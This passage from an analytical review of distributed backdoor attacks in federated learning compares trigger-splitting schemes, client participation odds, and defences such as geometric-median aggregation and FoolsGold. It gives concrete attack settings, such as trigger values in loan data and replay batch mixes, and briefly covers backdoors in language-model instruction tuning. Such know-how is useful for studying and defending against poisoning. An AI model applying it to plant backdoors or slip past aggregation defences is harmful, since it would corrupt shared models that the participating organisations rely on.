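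Another design from the group adapts each fragment to the density of the image, and a third generates a four-part trigger from the edges of each image, so the pattern differs between images. Gaps in the descriptions of the experiments make the results hard to judge. For the density-based attack, Lian and colleagues found a stated limit of 5% malicious clients among the six selected in a round, which is less than a third of one client, although the attack needs several. For the generated triggers, they found no absolute number of clients. No reported test of these two designs or the fractal one has the same clients use the whole trigger.

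In self-supervised learning, clients train on images without labels, so a malicious client has no label to change and must instead make the network represent marked images like images of the target class. Wang and colleagues mention BADFSS, an attack that plants a backdoor this way in federated training and affects whatever task the network later learns. A split trigger would work here only if its four fragments could still activate the backdoor together when each is tied to the target class through the network's internal representation alone.

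### Columns of a loan table

The most detailed example with data other than images is the loan experiment by Xie and colleagues, which uses tabular data. Each row describes one loan by 91 numerical features, and the model predicts the loan's status, such as "fully paid" or "late". The trigger consists of unusual values in six features. Three malicious clients get two features each, so a fragment is a pair of altered cells. To test the backdoor, the experimenter alters all six cells in one row.

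The six features are counts of bad credit events, including accounts more than 120 days overdue, bankruptcies and tax liens. The attacker sets them to 10, 80, 20, 100, 20 and 100, slightly above the highest values in the data. The target label is the status for loans that don't meet the lender's credit policy but have been fully paid. Only 1,988 of about 2.26 million loans have it, so a clean model would hardly ever predict it.

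In tabular data, the counterpart of a fragment's position is how much the model relies on the feature that holds it. The model relies little on the six features above. When Xie and colleagues instead used six important features, such as the outstanding principal and the size of the last payment, attack success was 0% after 20 honest rounds, compared with 85.72% for the unimportant features.

The likely reason is the same as for the black corner pixels of MNIST. Most borrowers have no tax liens, so the tax-lien input is usually zero and honest training barely changes its weights. The outstanding principal varies between loans and helps predict the loan's status, so honest clients frequently adjust its weights.

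In one respect, tables are easier to attack than images, because a cell can hold any number while a pixel's brightness has a maximum. A value of 100 is very large when every feature averages below 10, so even a small weight on it has a large effect on the result. Such an extreme value also makes the trigger easy to catch when it is used, because a simple range check would reject an application with more tax liens than any borrower in the data has ever had. A trigger made of ordinary values in an unusual combination would pass that check, but it would probably be harder for the model to learn.

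As with images, the only comparison in the loan experiment was with a single attacker.

Each client in this experiment holds all 91 columns for its own state's loans. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different columns about the same people, as a bank and a shop might. An attacker who controlled two such parties would have to split the trigger, because neither has all the columns. Lian and colleagues list vertical federated learning among the settings where the effect of splitting is still unknown.

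### Pieces of a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the chemical bonds are links, and a model might learn to predict whether the molecule is toxic. For graph data, a fragment is a small subgraph of a few linked nodes. A malicious client inserts it into some of its training graphs and then changes those graphs' labels. At test time, the attacker inserts all the subgraphs together.

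Xu, Koffas and Picek studied this attack in work published in 2022 and extended in 2024. According to Lian and colleagues, the main experiments have five clients, two or three of them malicious. That is a far larger share than four in 100, and the attacker has a majority when three are malicious.

In these experiments, a single fragment could be as effective as the whole trigger, which agrees with the later results for image bars. A single fragment could also be as effective when one attacker had trained on the whole trigger, whereas single image bars worked poorly in models trained that way.

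Graphs may differ from images because nodes have no fixed position. A bar in an image has a specific location, while a graph network often responds in much the same way wherever a subgraph is attached, and part of a densely linked trigger can closely resemble the rest. If this is the reason, each fragment is more like a smaller version of the whole trigger than a distinct piece of it.

The single attacker in that study was one client against two or three, so the usual problem with the baseline applies here too.

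Opt-GDBA, an attack that Yang and colleagues presented in 2024, optimises the shape of each subgraph and where it is attached, rather than fixing the fragments in advance. Lian and colleagues report that most tests used 40 clients, 20% of them malicious, with half of all clients selected in each round. A round of 20 clients therefore includes four malicious ones on average. The malicious clients mark half of their training graphs, a high proportion, and the attack runs for 200 rounds or more.

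Optimising the trigger makes the effect of splitting even harder to isolate, because a well-chosen subgraph might work just as well if all the malicious clients used it. A fair test would compare the split trigger with a whole trigger optimised with the same effort and used by the same clients.

### Slices of time

Each pixel in an event camera records a change in brightness when it happens, so a recording is a stream of events rather than a series of complete pictures. Researchers often process these recordings with spiking neural networks, which receive their input step by step. A trigger in such a recording can be spread over time as well as space. In a 2024 study of time-distributed backdoors, Abad, Picek and Urbieta split the trigger along the time axis, so that each malicious device trains on recordings in which the pattern appears only during that device's time slice. The complete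 trigger combines all the slices in one recording.

Lian and colleagues used recordings of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and hand gestures. Their experiments had 10, 25 or 50 devices, with two, four or eight attackers. In the main comparisons, the attackers marked a tenth of their data. The share of devices taking part in each round ranged from a tenth to all. When the server happened to select attackers only early in training, the model could lose the backdoor.

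That loss relates to when a device trains, not to which slice of the recording it marks, and is the same fading that honest training causes in image models. A question specific to time slices is whether the model needs them in the right order or reacts to any one of them. Order might matter here, as it can't for bars in a still image, because a spiking network carries some of its internal state from one step to the next, so an early slice could make it more sensitive to a later one. Testing each slice separately, and the slices in a shuffled order, would answer this.

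### Words in an instruction

In federated instruction tuning, several organisations train a shared language model on their own examples of instructions and good answers. A fragment could be a word or a short phrase, and the attacker would put all the fragments into one prompt to activate the backdoor. Lian and colleagues mention a 2026 preprint by Zhao, Hu and Liu on backdoors in this setting, but they ran no language experiments and do not establish what splitting the trigger contributes.

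Single words may work alone. Huang and colleagues needed extra training examples to keep their language model from reacting to either of its two trigger words alone. A malicious client that had only one of the words and always paired it with the attacker's answer would teach the model to react to that word.

Accidental activation would then be a bigger problem in text than in images, because people often type common words, while a row of four white pixels rarely appears in the corner of a photograph. An attacker could use rare words instead, but these would be more noticeable to anyone who reads the prompt.

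## How the attackers divide the work and take part

If the server never selects the client that holds the top left bar, the shared model can't learn that bar. Lian and colleagues call this a coverage failure. Attackers who all use the whole trigger don't have this problem, because any one of them can plant the complete pattern. Several attacks published since DBA try to make split triggers less dependent on the server selecting every client that holds a piece.

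### How often the attackers meet

Under random selection, the malicious clients rarely take part together. With four of them among 100 clients and ten drawn per round, the breakdown is:

| Malicious clients in a round | Share of rounds | Expected number in 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 130 |
| One | 30.0% | 60 |
| Two | 4.6% | 9 |
| Three | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| Four | 0.005% | 0.01 |

This adds up to about 80 malicious updates in 200 rounds, and three quarters of them arrive in a round with no other malicious update. The server almost never averages four fragments at once, so the model has to retain each fragment until the others arrive.

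Over 200 rounds, all four malicious clients will almost certainly take part, since the chance that the server never picks a given client is 0.9^200, less than one in a billion. In a short attack, some may be left out. All four take part within ten rounds only 18% of the time, and within 20 rounds 59% of the time. Some may also be left out in a large federation. If the server draws ten clients out of 10,000 each round, each malicious client has an 18% chance of taking part at least once in 200 rounds, and all four do so in about one in 900 attempts.

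Clients that do get selected are not all selected equally often. Each is selected 20 times in 200 rounds on average, but it would not be surprising for one client to be selected 12 times and another 28, which would give the second client's trigger fragment more than twice as much training. The fragments are also last trained at different times. One typically has to go back about 20 rounds to find an update from each of the four clients, whereas every round contains all four updates when the experimenter forces all four clients to take part.

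### Eighty updates in 20 rounds or in 200

Forcing four clients into 20 rounds also produces 80 malicious updates, but the results differ. Lian and colleagues report these average attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Network and trigger | Forced: right after | Forced: 100 rounds later | Random: right after | Random: 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, fragments | 92.4 | 26.0 | 86.4 | 43.6 |
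| ResNet-18, whole trigger | 92.0 | 32.0 | 87.0 | 53.2 |
| VGG-11, fragments | 87.2 | 27.3 | 75.4 | 44.3 |
| VGG-11, whole trigger | 87.6 | 35.1 | 81.1 | 60.8 |

Someone who tested the attack only with forced participation would overestimate its immediate danger and underestimate how long the backdoor lasts.

A likely reason is that malicious updates make up 40% of the average in a forced round, so the backdoor builds up quickly without going through a long stretch of honest training. With random selection, about two thirds of the rounds include only honest clients, and only the part of the backdoor that survives their updates accumulates. The randomly timed attack also ends 180 rounds later in training, when honest updates may disturb the model less. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

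*Beyond Traditional Threats* rejects forced participation because an attacker can't change how the server selects clients, and repeated participation by the same few clients might alert the server. Instead, the paper uses the staged schedule, in which each malicious client sends one enlarged update.

That schedule has the same problem. On CIFAR-10, the paper's 14 malicious clients attack between rounds 314 and 340, enough time for one injection every second round. If the server drew ten of 100 clients at random, two or more of the 14 would land in the same round about 42% of the time. Xie and colleagues found that enlarged updates work poorly when they arrive in the same round. An attacker could tell all but one of the selected malicious clients to behave honestly in that round, but the attack would then take longer and the clients would need a way to receive the order. The paper reports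 that the interval between injections had little effect on its results, so irregular gaps alone may not hurt the attack much.

### Fourteen combinations for fourteen clients

DBA uses disjoint fragments, so each bar belongs to exactly one client. The Full Combination Backdoor Attack (FCBA) in *Beyond Traditional Threats* instead gives each client a different combination of bars, covering every combination except the empty one and the full set. Four bars have 14 such combinations, so the attack needs 14 clients.

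The number of clients needed grows quickly with the number of parts. An attacker with six clients would have to cut the trigger into three parts, and five parts would require 30 clients. The rationale is that clients who see several bars together teach the model how the bars relate, which should make the backdoor harder to forget.

Each bar appears in seven of the 14 combinations. The attacker could lose any six clients and still have somebody training on every bar.

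The experiments compare FCBA with four-client DBA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the 16 most common classes of GTSRB. Both attacks use about the same number of altered pixels in total. On MNIST, an FCBA client marks three images in each batch of 64 with two bars on average, and 14 clients do this, for 3 × 2 × 14 = 84 bars. A DBA client marks 21 images with one bar each, and four clients do this, for 21 × 1 × 4 = 84. After 120 honest rounds, the attack success rates were:

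| Dataset | FCBA, 14 clients | DBA, 4 clients |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GTSRB | 57.8% | 0.95% |

FCBA clearly lasted longer than DBA, but it also injected 14 times instead of four, each time with an update multiplied by 100. An appendix reports two more versions of DBA meant to account for this difference. Both spread the attack over 14 injection rounds and alter the same number of pixels, but one uses four clients and the other uses 14. The four-client version lasted longer than ordinary DBA on all three datasets, while adding clients had no clear effect. This agrees with the staged experiment of Lian and colleagues, in which repeated injection accounted for most of the benefit and the number of separate clients for little.

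FCBA still outlasted the four-client version with 14 rounds, so the combinations themselves may help. But the appendix includes no version in which the 14 clients all use the whole trigger, which would be needed to show whether dividing it helps.

Lian and colleagues compared 14 clients using different combinations with the same 14 clients using the whole trigger, with random selection and without enlarging the updates. The different combinations did better in every seed. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, they led by 1.0 percentage point right after the attack and by 9.1 points after 100 honest rounds. On Fashion-MNIST with the small CNN, the corresponding leads were 0.2 and 1.9 points. Replacing one attacker with 14, all using the whole trigger, added 58.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 83.4 points on Fashion-MNIST after 100 rounds.

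The combinations therefore add little compared with the extra clients. A lead of 9.1 points is still notable because these bars sit close together in one corner, a layout in which four clients with one bar each finished 9.6 points behind the whole trigger on the same network. How the attacker allocates the bars can evidently determine whether splitting the trigger helps or hurts the attack, although the number of clients also differs in this comparison.

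### Overlapping shares

Yang, Li and colleagues developed SSRDBA (2025) for attackers who can't rely on every client. They borrowed the idea from secret sharing, a cryptographic method that divides a secret among several people so that any large enough group can reconstruct it.

The attackers can arrange n trigger fragments and n clients in a circle and give each client m neighbouring fragments. Each fragment then belongs to m clients and is missing only if all m are absent. When n − m + 1 clients take part, only m − 1 are absent, so every fragment has at least one holder present. With four fragments and two per client, any three clients cover the trigger. When m = 1, the scheme becomes DBA and needs all four clients.

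SSRDBA resembles secret sharing only in training, because a model trained by too few clients can still learn the fragments it has received.

The table compares schemes by the chance that the server has received at least one update trained on each bar. The server randomly selects ten of the 100 clients each round.

| What each malicious client holds | Malicious clients | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds |
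|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bar | 4 | 18% | 59% | 98% |
| Two neighbouring bars | 4 | 67% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| One of the 14 combinations | 14 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| The whole trigger | 4 | 98.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A single update rarely teaches the model a client's bar of the trigger unless the client scales up the update, so these figures show when learning can start, not when it succeeds. In a short attack, giving the attackers overlapping parts of the trigger helps a good deal, but giving each of them the whole trigger helps more.

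Lian and colleagues report SSRDBA experiments with federations of 30, 40 and 3,383 clients. In the two smaller federations, every client took part in every round, so those tests don't show the effect of selecting clients at random. They do test the effect of clients who refuse to cooperate, called "rebels" in the paper. SSRDBA used fewer attackers than the DBA version it was compared with (seven instead of 12 in the federation of 30) because the comparison held trigger size constant, but not the number of attackers.

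Lian and colleagues ran their own test of overlapping shares, giving four clients two neighbouring bars each and comparing them with the same clients holding one bar or all four. Each cell below gives the average success rate under random participation, in percent, right after the attack and then after 100 honest rounds.

| Dataset and network | One bar each | Two bars each | Whole trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
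| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.4, then 43.6 | 88.4, then 56.6 | 87.0, then 53.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 75.4, then 44.3 | 82.4, then 58.8 | 81.1, then 60.8 |
| MNIST, CNN | 36.0, then 29.0 | 78.8, then 64.2 | 92.0, then 67.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 40.6, then 25.3 | 94.3, then 79.6 | 94.4, then 79.3 |

With two bars per client, persistence was close to that of the whole trigger, with half as many trigger pixels on each marked image. Overlap also mostly eliminated the failures on small networks trained for only two passes, though MNIST runs still varied widely around their average.

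When the clients put the whole trigger on half as many images, so that both versions had about the same number of trigger pixels, the overlapping pairs led in every seed. On ResNet-18, they led by 3.4 points right after the attack and by 6.8 points after 100 rounds.

A simple explanation for these gains is that each bar gets more training. Over the whole attack, about 20 updates train any given bar when each client has one bar, about 40 when each has two, and all 80 when each has the whole trigger. Images marked with more bars also carry a stronger signal. Better coverage can't explain the gains, because all four clients almost certainly take part over 200 rounds anyway. Testing what SSRDBA is designed for would require removing one or two clients from the attack and seeing which schemes still work.

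### Fragments that refer to each other, and fragments that adapt

SATA, an attack that Ai and Cao published in 2025, uses local training to compensate for missing clients. Each malicious client has its own trigger fragment but also trains its local model to associate other fragments with that one. In the main setting, five of the 50 clients are malicious, and ten clients are drawn at random each round. An average of one malicious client therefore takes part per round, 2.5 times as many as in the standard setting, where four of 100 clients are malicious.

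Lian and colleagues report that SATA had an attack success rate of 86.7% on CIFAR-10 after 200 rounds of attack and 100 honest rounds. This is the best of three runs, so it can't be compared directly with averages over five seeds. The attack also limits the size of its updates and increases its strength gradually over the first 20 rounds. Either of these could help it last, as could the association between fragments.

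A drawback of association for the attacker is that a client must hold any other fragments it trains on, so an investigator who seizes one device may find much more of the trigger than one bar.

Feng and colleagues presented SADBA, a self-adaptive attack, at AAAI in 2025. It adjusts the fragments and the local training instead of fixing them in advance, and each client injects once. The paper reports the smallest percentage of malicious clients needed for the attack to work. Lian and colleagues point out that this is a percentage of all clients, not of those who take part in a round. With a population of 100, 4% can therefore mean four attackers in every round or one attacker every two or three rounds. The description of the larger experiment is also unclear, because the experiment has 500 clients but the paper describes the server as selecting ten out of 100.

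### Agreeing once or in every round

In DBA and FCBA, the clients coordinate only once, before the attack, to agree on the whole trigger, the target label and who gets which part. After that, a client can train as soon as the server selects it, without contacting the others. However, the plan can't respond if one client drops out or if the server selects another far more often. The staged schedule needs a little more coordination because the clients have to take turns.

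In other attacks, the malicious clients coordinate in every round. They might tune a trigger together, share fragments, or adjust their updates to fit each other. Lian and colleagues note that this requires a side channel and synchronized participation. Each client has to learn who else the server has selected, exchange data with them, and finish before the server stops accepting updates for the round.

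How hard it is to coordinate the attack depends on who the attackers are. Someone who controls infected phones can already send them commands. Two conspiring hospitals would have to keep exchanging messages throughout the attack, and any of those messages could later be used as evidence against them.

Random selection also limits what round-by-round coordination can achieve. With four malicious clients among 100, two or more are selected together in only about 5% of rounds, so in the rest there are no updates to coordinate. With 20 malicious clients, the share rises to about 64%. A 2022 attack that rotates and enlarges the malicious updates as a group avoided this problem by forcing all four attackers into every round. Such attacks are mainly meant to get past filters that examine each update, so their value depends on what those filters can detect.

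### Collusion with a whole trigger

In several attacks, the malicious clients collude without splitting the trigger. In CerP (Lyu et al., 2023) and its extended version, CoBA (2025), all malicious clients use the same trigger and optimize it together with their local models. Penalties during training keep each malicious model from drifting too far and control how similar the malicious models are to each other.

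By default, the attacker in CoBA controls 20% of the 100 clients, and ten clients are drawn at random. Lian and colleagues report that CoBA's success rate stayed above 60% through 100 honest rounds. In their own CIFAR-10 experiments with ResNet-18 and random selection, four attacking clients kept a success rate between 44% and 72%, depending on where the bars were and how the clients divided them. CoBA has five times as many attackers and an optimized trigger, so these figures don't show whether its collusion method works better.

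In CollaPois (Lai et al., 2025), the malicious clients share a complete backdoored model, and each sends updates that pull the global model towards it. In the earlier single-parameter example, every attacker would pull the value towards 0.700, so it doesn't matter much which of them the server selects. This avoids the coverage problem, and the clients don't have to coordinate in every round because they need to receive the model only once.

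### A different target for each client

Attackers can also divide the work by giving each client its own backdoor. One client might train the model to classify marked traffic signs as "stop", and another might use a different mark for "no entry". Liu, Man and colleagues (2024) call this kind of attack DMBA and examine it in *Act in Collusion* with three malicious clients under one controller.

They first adapted DBA by giving each client a white block in a different place and a different target label. On GTSRB, when one backdoor became effective, the success rate of an earlier one often dropped sharply. They then measured the cosine similarity between the clients' updates to the final layer, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity was slightly negative for all three pairs, between −0.04 and −0.17, so the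 updates partly cancelled each other out.

The clients in DBA avoid much of this conflict because they all use the same label. If the model already classifies images with one white bar as "2", a client with a similar bar nearby can build on that response. If the second client is training the model to output "7" instead, it has to suppress the existing response before it can teach its own. The shared label may be one reason why the first bar in DBA's staged schedule can still trigger the backdoor after three later replacements of the model.

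The remedy in DMBA is called backdoor replay. In each batch of 64 images, a malicious client marks eight with its own trigger and also includes three for each of the other two backdoors, leaving 50 clean images. For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran a version with 14 images for the client's own backdoor and none for the others, so the total number of marked images was the same. Success rates for the three backdoors at the end of the attack were:

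| Dataset | With replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.9%, 94.5%, 99.3% | 7.3%, 99.98%, 3.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.2%, 95.8%, 92.3% | 0%, 99.96%, 0% |
| GTSRB | 98.7%, 99.8%, 99.3% | 0%, 99.96%, 0% |

Only one backdoor survived on each dataset without replay. The similarities between the updates became positive with replay. In the main experiment, the backdoors lasted reasonably well: 30 rounds later, their success rates averaged 74.5% on CIFAR-100, 86.0% on CIFAR-10 and 90.3% on GTSRB.

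DMBA also gives each client a trigger that is hard to see, made by altering a different colour channel and spatial frequency. These hidden triggers contribute less to the attack's success than the replay does. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate at the end of the attack was 95.9% with the hidden triggers and 94.8% with visible triangles in different positions.

With replay, the attackers divide the work much less completely, since every client trains on every backdoor. Replay also scales poorly because each additional backdoor takes up three images in every client's batch. With ten clients, each would need 27 replay images and eight backdoor images of its own, leaving 29 clean images in a batch of 64. Sharing the images is easy when one person controls all the clients, but independent attackers with different goals would have to reveal their triggers to each other and use part of their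 own training on the others' backdoors.

### Networks without a server

In federations without a server, each client exchanges models with a few neighbours and averages what it receives. There is no single shared model, so an attacker's position in the network affects which clients it can reach.

Suppose the clients form a ring and each averages its parameter equally with those of its two neighbours. If a malicious client raises its value by 0.9, its neighbours' values rise by 0.3 after one exchange, and the next clients' values rise by 0.1 after two. Honest training counteracts the change at every step. With a split trigger, if a client is close to the attacker holding the first bar and far from the one holding the fourth, its model may respond strongly to the first bar and hardly at all to the fourth. Coverage of the trigger therefore depends on where the attackers are in the ring as well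 as on which clients are selected.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *DBA-DFL* that DBA's success rate dropped significantly when the attackers were unevenly placed. In their main experiments, 10 of the 40 clients are malicious. The attackers can talk to each other, but they know only their own neighbours and can't choose their positions, so they first have to work out how far apart they are.

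Each attacker trains its model to give a chosen label to one unusual image, for example to call a shark a "ship" when there is no class for sharks. The other attackers check how soon their own models give the same answer. The effect reaches nearby attackers early and distant ones late or only faintly. A separate neural network, trained beforehand on a federation with known connections, converts these differences over the first 100 rounds of training into estimated distances. The estimates become less accurate as the distance grows.

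The attackers then form clusters of nearby clients, and each cluster divides a complete trigger among its members. They randomly reassign the fragments within each cluster every round, so each fragment starts from different places over time. The table gives success rates for two methods of exchanging models.

| Method of exchange | DBA | Whole-trigger attack | Clustered fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
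| Swift | 65.6% | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| DSGD | 71.2% | 76.4% | 83.1% |

Ordinary DBA did 12.6 and 5.2 points worse than the whole-trigger attack. Liu and colleagues remark that this contradicts the reason for using DBA. The three attacks use the same number of trigger pixels, but it isn't clear from the paper how many clients run the whole-trigger version, so these results can't show what splitting the trigger contributes.

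The clusters resemble the overlapping shares in SSRDBA, because several clients in different places hold each part of the trigger. The ten attackers would divide a single trigger if they formed one cluster, and each would use the whole trigger if they formed ten. On the ring, the best results came from three or four clusters, at 83.1% for DSGD and 81.8% for Swift, and five clusters did worse. This suggests some division helps in such a network, but the differences between two, three and four clusters are at most three points.

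The extra computing time is small, about nine minutes in a three-hour run with 40 clients. Communication is the greater burden, because the attackers have to exchange information during the first 100 rounds and reassign fragments in every round after that.

### How many clients a real attacker could hold

The assumed share of malicious clients varies widely between these schemes. It is 4% in DBA's image experiments, 10% in SATA, 14% in FCBA, 20% by default in CoBA, and 25% in the experiments without a server. Lian and colleagues found shares of up to 40% in papers that use DBA to test a defence, and one such paper had six malicious clients out of ten.

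Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that an attacker in a large production system would realistically control only a fraction of one percent of the clients. The figure is their judgement of what is practical for an attacker, not a count of compromised devices.

CollaPois comes closest to that range, with tests in which the attacker controls 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of clients. One of its datasets has 3,400 clients, of which 1% take part in each round. At 0.1%, the attacker has three or four clients, which together supply about one update every 29 rounds. At 1%, it has 34 clients, which supply about one update every three rounds.

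With random selection and equal weights, the attacker's average share of the updates equals its share of the population, regardless of how many clients the server draws. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and they divide a trigger four ways, each fragment gets 0.025% of the total weight on average. In DBA's forced schedule, each fragment gets 10% in every round, 400 times as much. An attacker could make up part of the difference by enlarging its updates, at the risk of exposing them. Holding many more clients than fragments would solve the coverage problem, but if those clients were still 0.1% of the population, each fragment's average share of the weight would be just as small.

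In a federation of institutions, by contrast, ten hospitals may well all take part in every round, so forced participation matches how the system works. Two dishonest hospitals would supply 20% of the updates averaged in each round. They could split a trigger in two, but splitting it into four fragments, with one per hospital, would require four of the ten hospitals to collude.

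## What the server can see in a single client's update

Xie and colleagues say that splitting the trigger also makes the attack harder to catch, because a fragment is "more insidious" than the whole trigger and so more easily gets past defences that filter or reweight updates.

The server must judge from the update alone whether an honest client could have sent it. The claim holds only if training on 4 white pixels changes the parameters less conspicuously than training on 16.

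Nguyen and colleagues sort defences by when they act. Some remove or weaken suspicious updates before the server combines them, some replace the average with a more robust rule, and some repair the model after training. Only a defence that acts before or during the averaging can single out one client's update.

### How a fragment might change an update

Judging by the simple model with one weight per pixel, a smaller fragment need not produce a smaller update. In one training step, though, every white pixel's weight rises by the same amount, r. A client with the whole trigger raises 16 weights, which moves the model a distance of √16 × r = 4r. A client with one bar raises four weights and moves it 2r, half as far.

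The order reverses if the clients train until their backdoors work. To overcome a margin m, each pixel has to contribute m/16 in the whole 16-pixel trigger, but m/4 in a four-pixel fragment. The distances are then √16 × m/16 = m/4 for the whole trigger and √4 × m/4 = m/2 for the fragment. At least in this model, a fragment looks more ordinary than the whole trigger only if the client stops training before its backdoor works.

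Much of what makes a malicious update unusual does not depend on the trigger's size. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, a malicious MNIST client mislabels the same number of images whether it adds one bar of the trigger or all four. It also trains for longer than an honest client. The number of training passes multiplied by the learning rate is 0.5 for a malicious client and 0.1 for an honest one, so the malicious client can move its model about five times as far.

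### Distance from the geometric median

Instead of averaging the local models, a server can take their geometric median, as Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) proposed in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. Their method, RFA, looks for the point v that minimises

Σ α_k ‖v − w_k‖

where w_k is client k's model after local training, α_k is its weight, and ‖v − w_k‖ is the distance between the two points. With a single parameter and equal weights, this is the ordinary median.

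With a geometric median, an attacker gains little by enlarging its update, because clients with the same weight pull equally hard on the result however far their models are from it, whereas in an average a model twice as far away pulls twice as hard. Four attackers still pull four times as hard as one under the geometric median.

The method tolerates arbitrary models from clients with up to half of the total weight. The guarantee gets weaker well before that point, however. If malicious clients hold a share θ of the weight, the distance from the median to any chosen point is at most

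2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ)

times the distance from that point to the farthest honest model. The factor is 2.25 with one attacker among ten clients and 6 with four. These are worst cases, but they show that the number of attackers matters even to a defence that ignores how large their updates are.

To find the median, the server starts from an estimate and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average. *FedSECA* (2024), which presents a different robust aggregation rule, writes client i's weight in each step as

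β_i = α_i / max(ε, ‖v − w_i‖)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A client twice as far from the current estimate gets half the weight.

Xie and colleagues tested RFA under the repeated schedule and measured how far each attacker's update was from the final median. On MNIST, the four DBA clients had mean distances of 1.48, 1.41, 1.09 and 1.03, compared with 2.57 for the single attacker. With weights inverse to distance, the four clients together get

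1/1.48 + 1/1.41 + 1/1.09 + 1/1.03 ≈ 3.27

and the single attacker gets 1/2.57 ≈ 0.39. The ratio is about 8.4. A factor of four comes from the number of clients, and only the remaining factor of 2.1 comes from their smaller distances. The same calculation for all four datasets gives:

| Dataset | Distances, DBA clients | Distance, single attacker | Ratio of weights | Due to number | Due to distance |
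|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.48, 1.41, 1.09, 1.03 | 2.57 | 8.4 | 4 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 175.4, 175.5, 148.5, 175.3 | 196.1 | 4.7 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Tiny-imagenet | 396.7, 106.0, 374.3, 42.8 | 431.3 | 16.4 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Loan records | 0.71, 0.75, 0.73 | 0.81 | 3.3 | 3 | 1.1 |

These ratios are approximate because they are calculated from averages. The actual weights change from round to round, and the server divides them by a total that includes the honest clients. Xie and colleagues don't report the honest clients' distances, so readers can't tell from the table whether either 1.03 or 2.57 was unusual.

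On CIFAR-10 and the loan data, nearly all of the extra weight comes from the number of attackers. Distance from the median matters as much as the number of attackers only on Tiny-imagenet, where two of the DBA clients were far closer to the median than the other two. All four fragments are the same size there, so the difference may come from the clients' very uneven data.

Even the smaller distances may not be due to splitting, because several attackers also move the median towards themselves. Suppose each update is a single number, nine honest clients send the integers from −4 to 4, and one attacker sends 10. The median is 0.5, so the attacker is 9.5 away. If three more attackers sending 10 replace the honest clients that sent −3, 0 and 3, the median rises to 3 and every attacker is only 7 away, even though the attackers' updates are still 10.

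There may be a second effect. Four attackers plant a backdoor sooner than one. Once the shared model has the backdoor, a malicious client has less left to change, so its updates should become smaller whether or not the trigger is split.

DBA was more successful than the single attacker under RFA on all four datasets. On Tiny-imagenet, the single attacker failed for at least 80 rounds while DBA succeeded. On the loan data, both succeeded, but the single attacker needed more than 20 additional rounds. This comparison also lacks a run in which four clients all use the whole trigger, and Lian and colleagues didn't include RFA in their experiments.

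### Similar update histories

The server may be able to detect clients that share a hidden goal because their updates resemble each other. FoolsGold, a defence that Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) proposed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, relies on this similarity. They first showed that a second attacker can make an attack much more effective. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and the attackers held images of 1s labelled as 7s. The shared model mistook 35.9% of 1s for 7s with one attacker and 96.2% with two.

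FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far and computes the cosine similarity between these sums. It then lowers the learning rate of clients whose sums point in nearly the same direction. Fung and colleagues compare directions because an attacker can easily change an update's size, but can't change its direction much without weakening the attack. They use sums because a single update depends heavily on which images were in the batch. The method doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers.

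Splitting the trigger is most likely to work against this kind of defence, because clients with different bars train the model to detect different patterns, rather than the same one as they would if each had the whole trigger. But they all still train it to output "2", so their updates have that part in common.

Suppose that an update consists of a push towards the target label, of size c, a part that detects the trigger, of size s, and a part from the client's own data, of size h. The three parts are at right angles to each other, and the data parts of different clients are too. If two clients use the whole trigger, the cosine similarity of their updates is

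(c² + s²) / (c² + s² + h²)

and if they use fragments that have nothing in common, it is

c² / (c² + s² + h²)

With c = s = 1, the similarities are:

| Size of the data part, h | Whole trigger | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Splitting the trigger halves the similarity in each row. In the last row, the clients' own data dominates their updates, and even the attackers with the whole trigger look almost unrelated. Uneven data can thus hide both attacks. The halving holds only if different bars require entirely different changes to the model. If a convolutional network learns a single detector for short white lines, the updates of clients with neighbouring bars will be more alike.

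Honest clients can also push the model towards the target label. On CIFAR-10, a client whose photographs are mostly of birds sends updates that favour "bird", just as the attackers do. Xie and colleagues found that DBA got past RFA and FoolsGold more easily on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-imagenet when they divided the data less evenly among clients. Without a defence, its success rate hardly depended on how they divided the data.

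They also recorded the weights that FoolsGold gave to the attackers, where 1 means that a client keeps its full influence:

| Dataset | Sum, DBA clients | Average per DBA client | Single attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.82 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Tiny-imagenet | 2.35 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Loan records | 1.18 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

On every dataset except MNIST, FoolsGold gave each DBA client a lower weight on average than it gave the single attacker. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower weights to the shared target label, and DBA's better results to the larger sum of its weights. So on these three datasets, DBA's advantage comes from having enough clients to make up for the lower weight of each one.

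(For the loan data, the text of the paper says that FoolsGold gave the attackers high weights. That describes the single attacker's 0.98 better than the DBA clients' 0.31, 0.31 and 0.57.)

On MNIST, DBA reached a success rate of 91.55% in round 30, while the single attacker reached 2.91%. FoolsGold can hardly have caused the single attacker's failure, since it left that client's weight at 1.00. FoolsGold is the wrong defence against a lone attacker, which has no accomplice whose updates its own could resemble, so this comparison mostly repeats the one without a defence.

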